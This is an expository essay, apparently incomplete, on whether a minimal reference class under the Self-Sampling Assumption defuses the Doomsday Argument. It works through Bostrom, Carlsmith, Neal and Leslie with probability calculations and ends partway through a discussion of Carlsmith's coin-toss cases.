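# Does a minimal reference class under the Self-Sampling Assumption defuse the Doomsday Argument?

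## The Doomsday Argument and the choice of a reference class

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than ordinary evidence about wars, pandemics and asteroids suggests. The only unusual evidence it uses is your birth rank, your place in the sequence of all humans ever born, which is around 60 billion. You were born extraordinarily early if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, with trillions of people still to come, but at a fairly ordinary time if it dies out in the next few centuries. Defenders of the argument say this is a reason to expect early extinction.

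The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the Doomsday Argument. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting it at a meeting in Cambridge about forty years earlier and not publishing it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989 and became its most prolific defender, as Nick Bostrom (2002) recounts in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Richard Gott published a separate version in 1993, which predicts how long a thing will last purely from how long it has lasted so far. Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores everything else you know. For example, someone who has explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't predict its future from its age. Carter and Leslie's version avoids this problem because it starts from your ordinary estimate of the risks and then revises it.

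### From an urn to a birth rank

Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered from 1. A coin toss picks an urn, you draw a ball at random, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you should be 99.999% confident that you drew from the small urn.

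The Doomsday Argument applies the same reasoning to people instead of balls. If you knew everything about the risks to humanity but not your own birth rank, then on the hypothesis that there will be N humans in all, each rank from 1 to N would have probability 1/N of being yours. Suppose you then learned that your rank is about 60 billion. As long as a short human history and a long one both include that many people, you were more likely to have this rank in the short one, by exactly the ratio of the two totals. By Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, learning your rank therefore raises the probability of early extinction, an increase called the doomsday shift.

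One might object that nobody has ever been ignorant of their birth rank in this way. Bostrom doesn't think this alone defeats the argument, since the urn calculation would be the same if you saw the number as you drew the ball. But it is much less clear what you should have believed before learning your birth rank than before seeing the number on the ball. A defender has to describe a situation in which you have all your actual evidence about extinction risks, have no evidence about your rank, and agree that 1/N is the right probability.

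Bostrom considers a case in which you learn that the universe contains a million species much like ours. You then have no idea of your rank among all observers, but you still know that you are about the 60-billionth member of your own species. You can therefore be unsure where your species comes in the sequence while keeping your place within it fixed, so the case doesn't produce the 1/N probabilities for your place among humans. Bostrom does not resolve this problem for anyone who doesn't already find those probabilities compelling. Imagining that you don't know your rank makes the premise vivid but doesn't establish it, which would require a general rule for reasoning about which observer you are.

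### Two rules for reasoning about who you are

Carter's rule was that you have an equal prior probability of finding yourself in the situation of any "comparable" being. Leslie's looser rule, in *Testing the Doomsday Argument* (1994), was to prefer theories that make your own position fairly ordinary. Bostrom's more exact version is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. SSA is only a way of assigning probabilities, and nobody supposes that a random draw really took place.

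The members of the class are observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's conscious life. Whole people are too coarse a unit, because you can know exactly who you are and still not know where in your life you are. In Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory* (2002), a man with severe amnesia, the only person who ever exists, spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in the first room, so at any point he should be 2/3 confident that he is there. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as all moments are equally long, since only ratios enter the calculation. (Bostrom calls the rule for observer-moments the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, calls it simply SSA.)

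Your total evidence is all the information you have at a given moment, including your experiences and apparent memories. An epistemic copy of you is an observer-moment with exactly that total evidence. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you in an identical room would be one, and so would you tomorrow if someone wiped your memory overnight and replayed today's experience.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, puts SSA into a formula. For each possible world $w$, let $P(w)$ be its prior probability, which takes in the ordinary evidence about what the world is like but nothing about which observer in it you are. Let $n(w)$ be the number of observer-moments in $w$ that have your total evidence, and $r(w)$ the number that are in your reference class. Then

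$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w) = \frac{P(w)\; n(w)/r(w)}{\sum_i P(w_i)\; n(w_i)/r(w_i)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the posterior probability of a world is proportional to its prior probability times the fraction of your reference class in that world that shares your evidence.

The main rival is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that you should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain who have your evidence. Here the factor is just $n$:

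$$P_{\text{SIA}}(w) \propto P(w)\; n(w)$$

### The numbers

In Carlsmith's example, either 200 billion humans will ever live (early doom) or 200 trillion will (late doom). On ordinary evidence, early doom has a probability of 10% and late doom 90%.

Take all humans as the reference class, and suppose that an average life contains the same number of observer-moments, $m$, on both hypotheses. The number of moments with your evidence, $n$, is also the same on both, because the extra people in the long history live later and can tell that they aren't you. The odds of early doom against late doom are then

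$$\frac{0.1 \times n/(200 \text{ billion} \times m)}{0.9 \times n/(200 \text{ trillion} \times m)} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 1000 \approx 111$$

Odds of 111 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99%. Under SIA the odds are $0.1n : 0.9n$, so the probability of early doom stays at 10%.

How far you end up from your starting point depends on the prior. Bostrom uses the same two totals with a prior of 5% and gets about 98%. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, notes that you will end up nearly certain of early doom unless you began at about one in a thousand or less. (At exactly one in a thousand you would finish at roughly even odds.)

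The calculation considers only two hypotheses, though, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards this simplification as its most obvious problem. With a whole range of possible totals, under SSA you divide the prior of each total N by N. This raises the probability of smaller totals relative to larger ones whatever the prior was, but the final figure can be well below 99%. Leslie reports a lower figure in *Times Higher Education*, having moved from about 5% to 40% for extinction within five centuries, which multiplies the odds by about 13. Leslie also believed that the argument loses much of its force if the world is indeterministic, which may account for part of the difference.

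Carter's conclusion has become milder too. At the Cambridge meeting he assumed that population had always grown at a steady exponential rate, which would make the number of past lives similar to the number of people now alive and imply a cut-off within a few generations. Better population figures raised his count of past lives to around 100 billion, and he now expects a similar number in the future. The argument directly concerns only how many people there will be, and he leaves open whether they will live in a crowded world that ends soon or in a much smaller population that lasts a long time.

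SIA may look like an easy way to avoid the Doomsday Argument, and Olum adopts it. He argues that a world with a thousand times as many people makes you a thousand times as likely to exist, which exactly cancels the factor of a thousand against the long history. Carlsmith also prefers SIA but dislikes describing it as two huge shifts that happen to cancel, and the formula above has no shift to cancel.

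SIA has troubling implications in other cases. In one that Carlsmith borrows from Bostrom, the evidence is neutral between two cosmological theories, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion. If for all you know you could be any of these observers, SIA makes the second theory a trillion times more likely than the first before anyone has run an experiment. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this. Bostrom doesn't accept it, and anyone who agrees with him and keeps SSA has to say what belongs in the reference class $r$.

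### Who counts?

The factor of 1000 came entirely from $r$, so it matters a great deal who is in the reference class. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, describes a coin toss after which a man appears in Room 1 whatever the result, and Room 2 stays empty unless the coin lands heads. You find that you are the man in Room 1. If Room 2 would have held another man, and he is in your reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/3. If it would have held a rock, the probability is surely 1/2, since you could never have found yourself being a rock. The reference class therefore excludes rocks, as well as armchairs and bacteria. Chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people with severe brain damage and superintelligent computers are harder to place.

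You can often leave borderline cases undecided, because the answer is the same either way if all the hypotheses you are considering imply the same number of observers. The choice matters when the hypotheses differ over how many borderline beings exist. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You find that you are human. Your probability for heads should be 99% if the reference class includes chimpanzees and 50% if it doesn't. Olum finds it strange that you would need to know about the mental capacities of chimpanzees when you already know you aren't one.

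The same thing can happen with our descendants. Suppose that the 200 trillion people in Carlsmith's long history are 200 billion biological humans followed by a vast number of brain emulations (working computer models of human brains). If emulations are in the reference class, the probability of early doom rises to 99%. If they aren't, $r$ is the same on both hypotheses and the probability stays at 10%. Carlsmith thinks it objectionably ad hoc to exclude emulations merely to avoid the argument's conclusion. I think including them merely to preserve the argument would be no better.

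Bostrom points out that if the reference class excludes biologically or technologically enhanced descendants, the argument makes it likely that humans in the narrow sense will come to an early end. They could do so by turning into something else.

Carter's word "comparable" leaves all of this open. *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials* (Carter 2011) gives each kind of being a weight, its "anthropic quotient", which is 1 for an average adult human, presumably lower for chimpanzees and our pre-Neanderthal ancestors, and possibly above 1 for superhuman extraterrestrials. This would turn $r$ into a weighted sum and remove the sharp boundary. But someone still has to choose the weights, and the answer would be just as sensitive to them as to the boundary.

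### Leslie's answer

Leslie suspected that not much depends on the choice of reference class. He reasoned that if humanity avoids disaster, the next few centuries will be full of ordinary humans, so the Doomsday Argument's warning applies to those centuries however we classify our remote descendants. Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about machine intelligence expected it to reach human level before 2050.

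Leslie also gave a more general answer, that the reference class should depend on the question. Suppose you want to know how many red balls are in an urn. Because "red" is vague, you decide which shades count as red, check whether your ball is one of them, and calculate as before. Similarly, if you are interested in the future of two-armed humans, you count only them, and if you are interested in all our descendants, however modified, you count them all.

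This runs into difficulty with odd classes, such as everyone born in the same week as you or later. You are among the first members of that class, so by the usual reasoning humanity should have ended almost as soon as you were born. Leslie replies, crediting Carter, that the prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is so tiny that even a large shift leaves it small.

Bostrom calls this proposal unworkable, and his counterexample is hard to answer. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at exactly the same time as humanity, and you give a 25% probability to this happening before 2100. You belong both to the class of humans and to the class of people who know about Crick and Watson, and the two classes give different results. To use invented figures, suppose survival past 2100 would mean ten times as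 many humans in all but a hundred times as many people who know about Crick and Watson. Then your 25% becomes 77% with the first class and 97% with the second. Adjusting the prior can't help, because both calculations use the same one. You could make the results agree by using a different prior in each, but those numbers would no longer be your opinion about the risk.

SSA needs one reference class for a given person at a given time. Bostrom's constraints exclude rocks, and any class so narrow that it leaves out everyone born before you, but they still allow a great many classes. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) concedes that how to apply the principle is controversial, but still thinks it safe to conclude that our chances of colonizing the galaxy aren't high.

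One candidate is what Bostrom calls the minimal reference class, or ℜ0, which contains only you and your epistemic copies. It excludes anyone who can tell themselves apart from you, whatever they are made of, so we don't have to decide whether chimpanzees or emulations count. It also excludes the trillions of people who may live after us. This makes $r$ equal to $n$, and the factor of 1000 disappears.

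## Why comparing yourself only with indistinguishable observers removes the shift

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom defines ℜ0 as the class of all observer-moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from yours. Two observer-moments are subjectively indistinguishable if neither can tell which of the two it is. Being able to say "I am this one, not that one" doesn't count, since either could say it. Your class therefore includes someone whose brain is in precisely the same state as yours, but not someone who differs from you only in having a pain in a finger when yours is in a toe.

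Bostrom also treats two brains as indistinguishable if they differ only in ways that their owners can't notice. In a long row of people whose toe pains get very slightly worse from one person to the next, nobody could tell their own pain from their neighbour's, but the person at one end could easily tell theirs from the pain at the other end. Taken literally, then, the relation is not transitive, since A can be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A and C differ noticeably. Bostrom wants each possible observer-moment to fall into exactly one reference class. Indistinguishability in this sense can't produce such classes, because B would share a class with A and with C, who don't share one with each other.

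Bostrom gives a safer definition in a footnote to his proof, on which two observer-moments share a class under ℜ0 if and only if they have the same total evidence. Sameness of evidence is transitive, so the classes can't overlap. The definition has the odd implication that somewhere along the row two neighbours have different evidence but can't notice the difference. This is a puzzle about what evidence is, and it doesn't affect the calculations below.

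Schneider and Olum (2013) argue in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* that a reference class can't be smaller than this, because by definition you might be any of your epistemic copies. If you left one out, you would be certain that you weren't that observer, which nothing in your evidence supports. Suppose you know that someone will copy the state of your brain into 100 computer simulations tonight. Schneider and Olum, who assume that a faithful simulation of a brain is conscious, think you should wake up believing at odds of 100 to 1 that you are one of the simulations. SSA with ℜ0 gives this answer, since it spreads your confidence evenly over your copies within a world. ℜ0 differs from larger classes in how you use it to compare one world with another.

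### The derivation

Under SSA you weight the prior of each world by $n/r$. With the minimal class, everyone in the class has your evidence. So $r = n$, and for any world with at least one copy of you,

$$\frac{n(w)}{r(w)} = \frac{n(w)}{n(w)} = 1$$

You can rule out worlds with no copy, because you yourself would not be in them. For the worlds that remain,

$$P_{\text{min}}(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{i:\, n(w_i) \geq 1} P(w_i)}$$

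The denominator is the same for every remaining world, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change, whether a world has one copy of you or a billion. Bostrom proves that the odds between two hypotheses also stay the same if each guarantees that someone has your evidence.

For Carlsmith's two histories, which began at 10% for early doom and 90% for late doom, the odds are now

$$\frac{0.1 \times n/n}{0.9 \times n/n} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

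and the probabilities stay at 10% and 90%. The totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion no longer appear anywhere in the calculation. With all humans in the class, your birth rank was a thousand times less likely on the long history. With the minimal class, everyone you compare yourself with has the same evidence about their rank as you do, so having that evidence has probability 1 on either history. The same goes for a whole range of possible totals, each of which keeps its prior.

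The cancellation also disposes of some awkward questions about counting. Schneider and Olum ask whether a simulation counts as one observer or two if the computer does every calculation twice for reliability. Under SIA the answer affects how likely you should think the world containing that computer is. Under the minimal class it doesn't, because the second observer would add to both $n$ and $r$. (It would still affect how confident you should be that you are the simulation, given that such a world is real.)

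### Black beards and white beards

Bostrom applies the rule to Incubator, a miniature version of the Doomsday Argument. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates a black-bearded man in one room and a white-bearded man in another, and on tails it creates only the black-bearded man. Each man created knows the set-up and spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. Counting one observer-moment per man per hour gives four on heads and two on tails. The black-bearded man is like an early human, who exists whether history is short or long, and the white-bearded man is like the later people who exist only if it is long.

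Suppose the lights come on and you see a black beard. With the universal reference class, which contains all observer-moments, one moment in four has your evidence on heads and one in two on tails. The probability of heads is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

With the minimal class, the fraction is 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The table gives this probability at each stage, with SIA for comparison.

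| Your situation | Universal class | Minimal class | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| You see a black beard | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| You see a white beard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SIA and the minimal class both give heads a probability of 1/2 once you have seen your black beard in the mirror. Under SIA you begin by favouring heads, because it puts twice as many people in the dark, and you return to 1/2 when you see the beard. Under the minimal class you are at 1/2 throughout, which seems to conflict with conditionalization, the standard rule that when you learn something, you adopt the probabilities you already held conditional on it.

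The black-bearded man may not have exactly the same evidence on heads as on tails. Bostrom therefore supposes that, once the lights are on, the man may or may not have a pain in his little toe, and that he knows of no connection between the pain and the coin. That makes four worlds (heads or tails, pain or no pain), each with probability 1/4. If he sees that his beard is black and his toe hurts, only one heads world and one tails world contain anyone with his evidence. The pain halves the chance that someone has this evidence on either result, so the probability of heads is still 1/2.

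### When the minimal class favours crowded worlds

The halving won't always be equal. A hypothesis usually covers many possible worlds, and perhaps only some of them contain a copy of you. You discard the others, so for any hypothesis $h$,

$$P_{\text{min}}(h) \propto P(h) \times P(\text{at least one copy of you} \mid h)$$

The world contains someone with your evidence, and hypotheses can differ in how likely they make this fact. Your prior has to reflect it before you compare yourself with anyone.

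Two cases from Carlsmith bring out the effect. In both, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and two on tails. In the simpler case, everyone God creates is certain to have the same evidence, A. Then a copy of you exists either way, and heads has probability 1/2. In the other case, God tosses a further coin for each person to decide whether they get evidence A or evidence B, and you find that you have A. On heads there was a 1/2 chance that anyone would have A. On tails there were two chances, which makes it 3/4. The probability of heads is now

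$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac34} = \frac25$$

The same calculation works for any number $k$ of equally likely states of evidence. On heads, the chance that someone has yours is $1/k$. On tails it is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^2$, or $2/k - 1/k^2$. So

$$P_{\text{min}}(\text{heads}) = \frac{1/k}{1/k + 2/k - 1/k^2} = \frac{1}{3 - 1/k}$$

This is 1/2 when $k$ is 1, 2/5 when $k$ is 2 and about 0.345 when $k$ is 10, and it approaches 1/3 as $k$ grows. SIA gives 1/3 for every $k$. Real people's evidence includes all their memories and sensations, so $k$ is enormous and the two rules give nearly the same answer. Even details irrelevant to the coin have this effect, as long as two people are unlikely to share them.

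The universal class gives 1/2 in both of Carlsmith's cases. When only one of the two people on tails has A, that person is half of the reference class, so you halve the weight of that world. This exactly offsets the extra chance that someone would have A. The same kind of penalty produces the doomsday shift, because you mark down a world for containing people who aren't you. The minimal class removes the penalty and leaves a preference for worlds where more people might have had your evidence.

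In *Learning from the fact that you exist* (2021), Carlsmith remarks that SIA fits the idea behind the minimal class, that only people in your epistemic situation should matter. But SIA weights a hypothesis by the expected number of your copies, while the minimal class weights it by the probability that there is at least one. These weights are almost equal as long as a second copy is very unlikely.

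This is awkward for anyone who rejected SIA because it favours worlds with more observers. The standard illustration is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, which involves two cosmological theories, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion. The philosopher accepts SIA and tells scientists not to bother with a cheap experiment that would settle which theory is right. In Carlsmith's retelling, the philosopher bets on the larger theory even when the other evidence is a thousand to one against it, loses, and then mortgages the house to bet again.

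With the minimal class, how strongly you should favour the larger theory here depends on the chance that any given observer would have your evidence. If that chance is so small that even a trillion trillion observers probably wouldn't include a copy of you, you should favour the larger theory by very nearly a trillion to one, just as the philosopher does. If the chance were one in a trillion, at least one copy would have a 63% probability of existing on the smaller theory and would be almost certain to exist on the larger, so you would favour the larger by a factor of only about 1.6. Once a copy is almost certain on both theories, you have no preference. The minimal class therefore avoids the philosopher's conclusion only if both universes are big enough to make a copy of you very likely.

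### Why the doomsday result survives

None of this gives the long history an advantage over the short one. The two hypotheses agree about everyone born so far, so they give the same probability to someone having your evidence. The other 199.8 trillion people in the long history live later, and they know it because they remember things that haven't happened yet. None of them could have had your evidence, so however many there are, they don't make it more likely that a copy of you exists.

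Carlsmith describes a cosmological case with the same structure. Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and the two theories disagree about its size. Observers elsewhere can tell that they aren't at the centre. Someone who accepts SIA then has no reason to favour the larger sphere and can wait for the experiment.

Some of our descendants might be exceptions, because a simulated person could live in the distant future without knowing it. Schneider and Olum suggest that some future simulations may be deliberate copies of you or me. If the simulations only replicate people who really lived, they add copies of you only to worlds that already contained you, so they make no difference under the minimal class, though under SIA they would raise the probability of the long history. If they are of invented people from our period, they provide new chances for someone to have your evidence,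 and the long history becomes more likely under both the minimal class and SIA. Neither kind of simulation produces a shift towards early extinction.

### The same verdicts without a reference class

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gets these results without a reference class. Under his rule, you condition on the fact that someone exists with all of your memories, but not on the "indexical" information that this someone is you.

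Neal uses an example to show why it matters to condition on all the details. Experimenters recruit you and possibly other people, and the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each of you goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there were 20 subjects is 6.9% and the probability that you were the only one is 0.9%. Neal thinks this is wrong, because a study with 20 subjects was 20 times as likely to recruit you as a study with one. Suppose you instead condition on the fact that someone with your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding got the sequence. Two subjects are very unlikely to match on all of that, so each additional subject adds almost the same chance of a match. The probabilities become 9.5% and 0.5%, a ratio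 of 20 to 1 before rounding.

Under Neal's rule, you multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gives to someone having your memories. The minimal class gives the same formula, and Carlsmith worked out the figures of 1/2 and 2/5 for views like Neal's. However, Neal's rule gives probabilities only for what the universe contains, whereas SSA with the minimal class also specifies how to divide your confidence among your copies. But Neal doesn't have to defend a choice of class. Neal thinks such a choice expresses an ethical judgement, if anything, and shouldn't affect what we believe about human extinction.

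Let $r$ be your birth rank. Under this rule, the probability that someone has rank $r$ and all your other memories is tiny, but it is the same for every total $N$ that is at least $r$. You therefore discard totals smaller than $r$ and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. In Neal's example, a 50% prior probability of colonizing the galaxy stays at 50%, whereas the Doomsday Argument would cut it to about 0.1%. The rule also deals with a version of the argument about intelligent species in general, which treats our early rank as evidence that such species usually die out early. Under Neal's rule, only the number of species with at least $r$ members matters, not how long they last after that.

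Like the minimal class, Neal's rule favors crowded worlds, and Neal argues that this is often reasonable. For example, a theory might restrict Earth-like planets to a special region containing a tenth of the galaxy's stars, when we don't yet know whether the sun is in it. Neal's rule cuts the odds of this theory to a tenth of what they were, relative to a theory that allows such planets everywhere. If a few intelligent beings also lived in the atmosphere of every star, the ones in our sun would make the same cut when they discovered us, because on the restrictive theory their star was unlikely to have an inhabited planet. They would have the same information as we do, so it would be strange for us to disagree with them.

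I think this comparison makes the preference much less objectionable, but it doesn't settle the matter because, as Neal acknowledges, someone who rejects SIA can also agree with the star-beings by putting them and us in one large reference class. The star-beings must then favour the restrictive theory before they have looked at any planets, merely because it makes beings like themselves less unusual. This is the same kind of reasoning as the Doomsday Argument, and Neal expects anyone who dislikes that argument to dislike this too. The comparison also works only for theories on which the universe is the same size but the density of observers differs. When the theories involve different sizes, as in the Presumptuous Philosopher, Neal thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion.

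## The cost for scientific evidence in a very large universe

The minimal class stops favouring crowded worlds once a universe is so large that it almost certainly contains a copy of you. But with this class, measurements in a universe that large are no longer evidence about what kind of universe you live in. This is a worse problem, and it is Bostrom's reason for rejecting the class.

The problem comes from freak observers, which are observers produced by random physical fluctuations. Very rarely, a black hole will emit a working brain among its radiation, or a cloud of gas will condense into one. Such a brain could be in any state, including that of a physicist who has just read an instrument. In a big enough universe, such a brain exists somewhere for every possible reading, whatever the laws of nature are.

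Neal points out that ordinary errors are enough to raise this problem. Equipment fails, and scientists can be unlucky, incompetent or dishonest, so the chance that a given observation is wrong is almost always at least one in a billion. The observable universe quite likely has more than a billion inhabited planets, and their inhabitants have probably made many misleading observations. You therefore learn very little from the fact that someone, somewhere, got a certain reading. The reading is useful evidence because you got it and most people who take readings get correct ones.

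### Why the measurement leaves the odds unchanged

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe, and its temperature is about 2.7 K. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom compares two theories of a very large universe, T1 and T2. On T1, most observers measure the values we do, and only a small minority are deluded. On T2, the true values are different (for example, the background is at 3.1 K), and only deluded observers get our results.

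You measure 2.7 K, which ought to be strong evidence for T1. Suppose, for illustration, that nearly everyone who takes the measurement gets 2.7 K if T1 is true, but only one in a billion does if T2 is true. If your reference class contains everyone who takes the measurement, your reading favours T1 by about a billion to one.

Bostrom proves that ℜ0 can't deliver this result. Under the minimal class, a theory's probability is proportional to its prior times the chance it gives to someone having your total evidence $e$. Both theories make it certain that someone has $e$, so only the priors are left:

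$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid e)}{P(T_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}$$

Vastly more people get your reading if T1 is true, but their number cancels out, as it did in the doomsday calculation. Repeating the measurement doesn't help as long as, on either theory, the universe is big enough to contain someone with the whole record of results.

You can still use measurements to learn where you are. Suppose a single multiverse contains one region where the temperature is 2.7 K and another where it is 3.1 K. Nearly all your copies are in the 2.7 K region, so you are probably there. Tomasik makes this point about physical constants in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, and adds that you can't learn which kind of huge multiverse exists by spreading your confidence over your copies.

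### Blackbeards and Whitebeards

Bostrom also gives a version with no exotic physics. There are three rooms with one person in each. On theory T1, two of the beards are black and one is white, while on T2, one is black and two are white. The two theories start out equally likely. Everyone can see their own beard but not the other rooms, and you find that yours is black.

If the reference class includes all three people, two thirds of them have your evidence under T1 and one third under T2, so the probability of T1 rises to 2/3. With the minimal class, it stays at 1/2 because everyone in the class has a black beard under both theories. Bostrom regards 1/2 as plainly wrong. Both theories have the same number of observers, so a difference in population can't explain the result.

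The example depends on the people being indistinguishable apart from their beards. Suppose instead that each has one of $k$ equally likely sets of other memories. As in Carlsmith's coin toss with one or two people, the chance that a black-bearded person has yours is $1/k$ on T2 and $2/k - 1/k^2$ on T1, so the minimal class gives

$$P_{\text{min}}(T_1) = \frac{2 - 1/k}{3 - 1/k}$$

This is 1/2 when $k$ is 1, 3/5 when $k$ is 2 and about 0.655 when $k$ is 10, and it approaches the correct 2/3 as $k$ grows. So the minimal class gives observations about the right weight as evidence when a copy of you is unlikely to exist, but it fails when copies are almost guaranteed.

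### Neal's limit on the size of the universe

Neal relies on this to deal with misleading observations. His rule, which conditions on someone having all your memories, gives nearly the same results as the minimal class. Suppose the chance that anyone has all your memories apart from the temperature reading is a tiny $\varepsilon$. The chance that someone has those memories and a reading of 2.7 K is then about $\varepsilon$ on T1 and, with the invented error rate above, $\varepsilon/10^9$ on T2. The measurement therefore favours T1 by a billion to one, as it should. If the universe is so large that both chances are practically 1, the measurement no longer favours T1.

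Neal therefore considers only universes too small to be likely to contain a second person with your memories, and estimates how large they can be. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons. Even at one bit per neuron, there are about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of memories. Even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with 10 billion people in each of 10 billion generations, there would be only $10^{42}$ observers. The universe would have to be about $10^{29{,}999{,}999{,}958}$ times as large as the part we can see before a duplicate of you became likely.

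*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) lists several cosmological theories that predict an infinite universe, including eternal inflation, in which some region of space is always expanding rapidly, and the open and flat universes of conventional cosmology. Neal accepts that the rule doesn't solve the problem of freak observers in an infinite universe, and recommends ignoring infinity for the time being. He doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could be crucial to what we infer about our own small region. Infinity would also cause trouble for ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics, so we don't know what else we would have to revise.

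Setting aside infinite universes is a sensible working policy, and Bostrom does it too. But Neal's restriction also excludes finite universes above a certain size. This is a large concession, because it means that whether your reading is evidence about the background radiation depends on how much universe there is far beyond what you can see.

Neal's rule also makes such universes probable, so you can't dismiss them as unlikely. Tomasik objects that the rule favours the largest universes, since they make it most likely that someone like you exists, and Neal grants that it favours them very strongly. On Neal's rough figures, the chance that a universe of the observable size contains someone with your memories is around $10^{-29{,}999{,}999{,}958}$, while in a sufficiently huge one it is practically 1. Even if you initially gave the huge universe a probability of one in a trillion, you would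 end up almost certain of it. Anyone who follows the rule without the restriction therefore comes to believe in the kind of universe where measurements can't help them choose between theories.

SIA also favours large universes, but under SIA the measurement is still evidence. If T1 and T2 have the same finite number of observers, T1 has about a billion times as many people with your reading, so SIA favours T1 by that factor.

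### A slightly wider class

Anyone who wants to keep SSA and reject SIA has to add more people to the reference class, though perhaps not many. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied* (2002), Bostrom describes a class called ℜe, which consists of your copies and the observer-moments that differ very slightly from yours.

Suppose the reference class includes people like you who read 2.6, 2.7 or 2.8 K. On T1 nearly all of them read 2.7 K, because that is the true value. On T2 they are all deluded, and random delusions are no more likely to produce 2.7 K than either of the other readings, so only about a third of them share your reading. Your reading therefore favours T1 by 3 to 1. A freak observer's other experiences are random too, and if twenty features of your evidence vary in this way, the factor is $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion.

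Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. If T2 is true, an astronomer with a faulty instrument may still be right about everything else, so a single reading might favour T1 by only 3 to 1. To recover the full billion to one, the class has to include the astronomers who correctly read 3.1 K. They are otherwise much like you, so a defender of SSA has no obvious reason to exclude them.

None of this requires the reference class to include anyone from the distant future. Bostrom argues that our remote descendants may have very different beliefs and interests from ours, and that their minds may run on technologically enhanced brains or on something else. The Doomsday Argument counts against such a future only if you make the strong assumption that these descendants still belong in your reference class.

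Bostrom counts this sensitivity against the argument, because an inference is more scientific the less it depends on the choice of reference class. The usual criticism of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann does well by this standard. Boltzmann tried to explain the order around us as a random fluctuation in a disordered universe, but much smaller patches of order would be far more common, so his theory implies that we should expect to find ourselves in one. This criticism works with any reference class that includes people like us who see a somewhat smaller patch.

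However, Bostrom admits in a footnote that the Doomsday Argument is more persuasive against a future containing very many people in states much like ours. This seems hard for him to avoid, because someone just like you but born ten years later is about as similar to you as someone who measured 2.8 K.

The remaining doomsday shift depends on how many later people are similar enough to us to belong to the reference class. If they all are, the probability of early doom in Carlsmith's example rises from 10% to about 99%, as before. If only one in a thousand of the additional people qualifies, the class has about 400 billion members under late doom and 200 billion under early doom, and the probability of early doom rises to 18%. It stays at 10% only if none of the additional people qualify. Leslie's warning about the next few centuries largely survives, because he expected them to be full of ordinary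 humans.

### Carlsmith's two coin tosses

Carlsmith objects that Bostrom chooses intermediate classes to get the answers he wants, without independent justification. If the class falls somewhere between your copies and all observers, why should it be humans rather than primates, or people with roughly your values? Without an account of what a reference class is, it is unclear what rules out one containing only Carlsmith, Winston Churchill and the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*.

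Carlsmith thinks the best version of SSA puts all observer-moments in the reference class. This handles the temperature measurement easily but restores the doomsday shift at full strength. Lacki notes that a society spanning the galaxy might have about $10^{20}$ members at any one time. If we found evidence of such a society, we would have to conclude, because of this shift, that scientists had faked the data, even if we had previously put the chance of a hoax at one in a billion.

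Carlsmith also uses two tosses of a fair coin to argue that Bostrom's approach fails by its own standard. In the extra-people toss, God creates one person with a red jacket whichever way the coin lands, and adds a million people with blue jackets if it lands tails. In the fixed-number toss, God creates a million people either way. If the coin lands heads, they all get red jackets, and if it lands tails, one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. In both cases the lights are on and you see that your jacket is red.

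The extra-people toss resembles the Doomsday Argument, with the blue-jacketed people as the later generations. Bostrom wants the probability of heads to be 1/2, and he gets that result in similar cases by limiting your reference class to people who know what you know. In the fixed-number toss, which resembles the temperature measurement, he needs heads to be nearly certain.

| Probability of heads | Extra-people toss | Fixed-number toss |
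|---|---|---|
| Class of all observers | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Class of those who know they wear red | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/2 | 0.999999 |
| What Bostrom wants | 1/2 | close to 1 |

A class in between doesn't help. If it includes everyone in red and a fraction $b$ of the people in blue, the probability of heads in both tosses is very nearly

$$\frac{1 + 10^6\, b}{2 + 10^6\, b}$$

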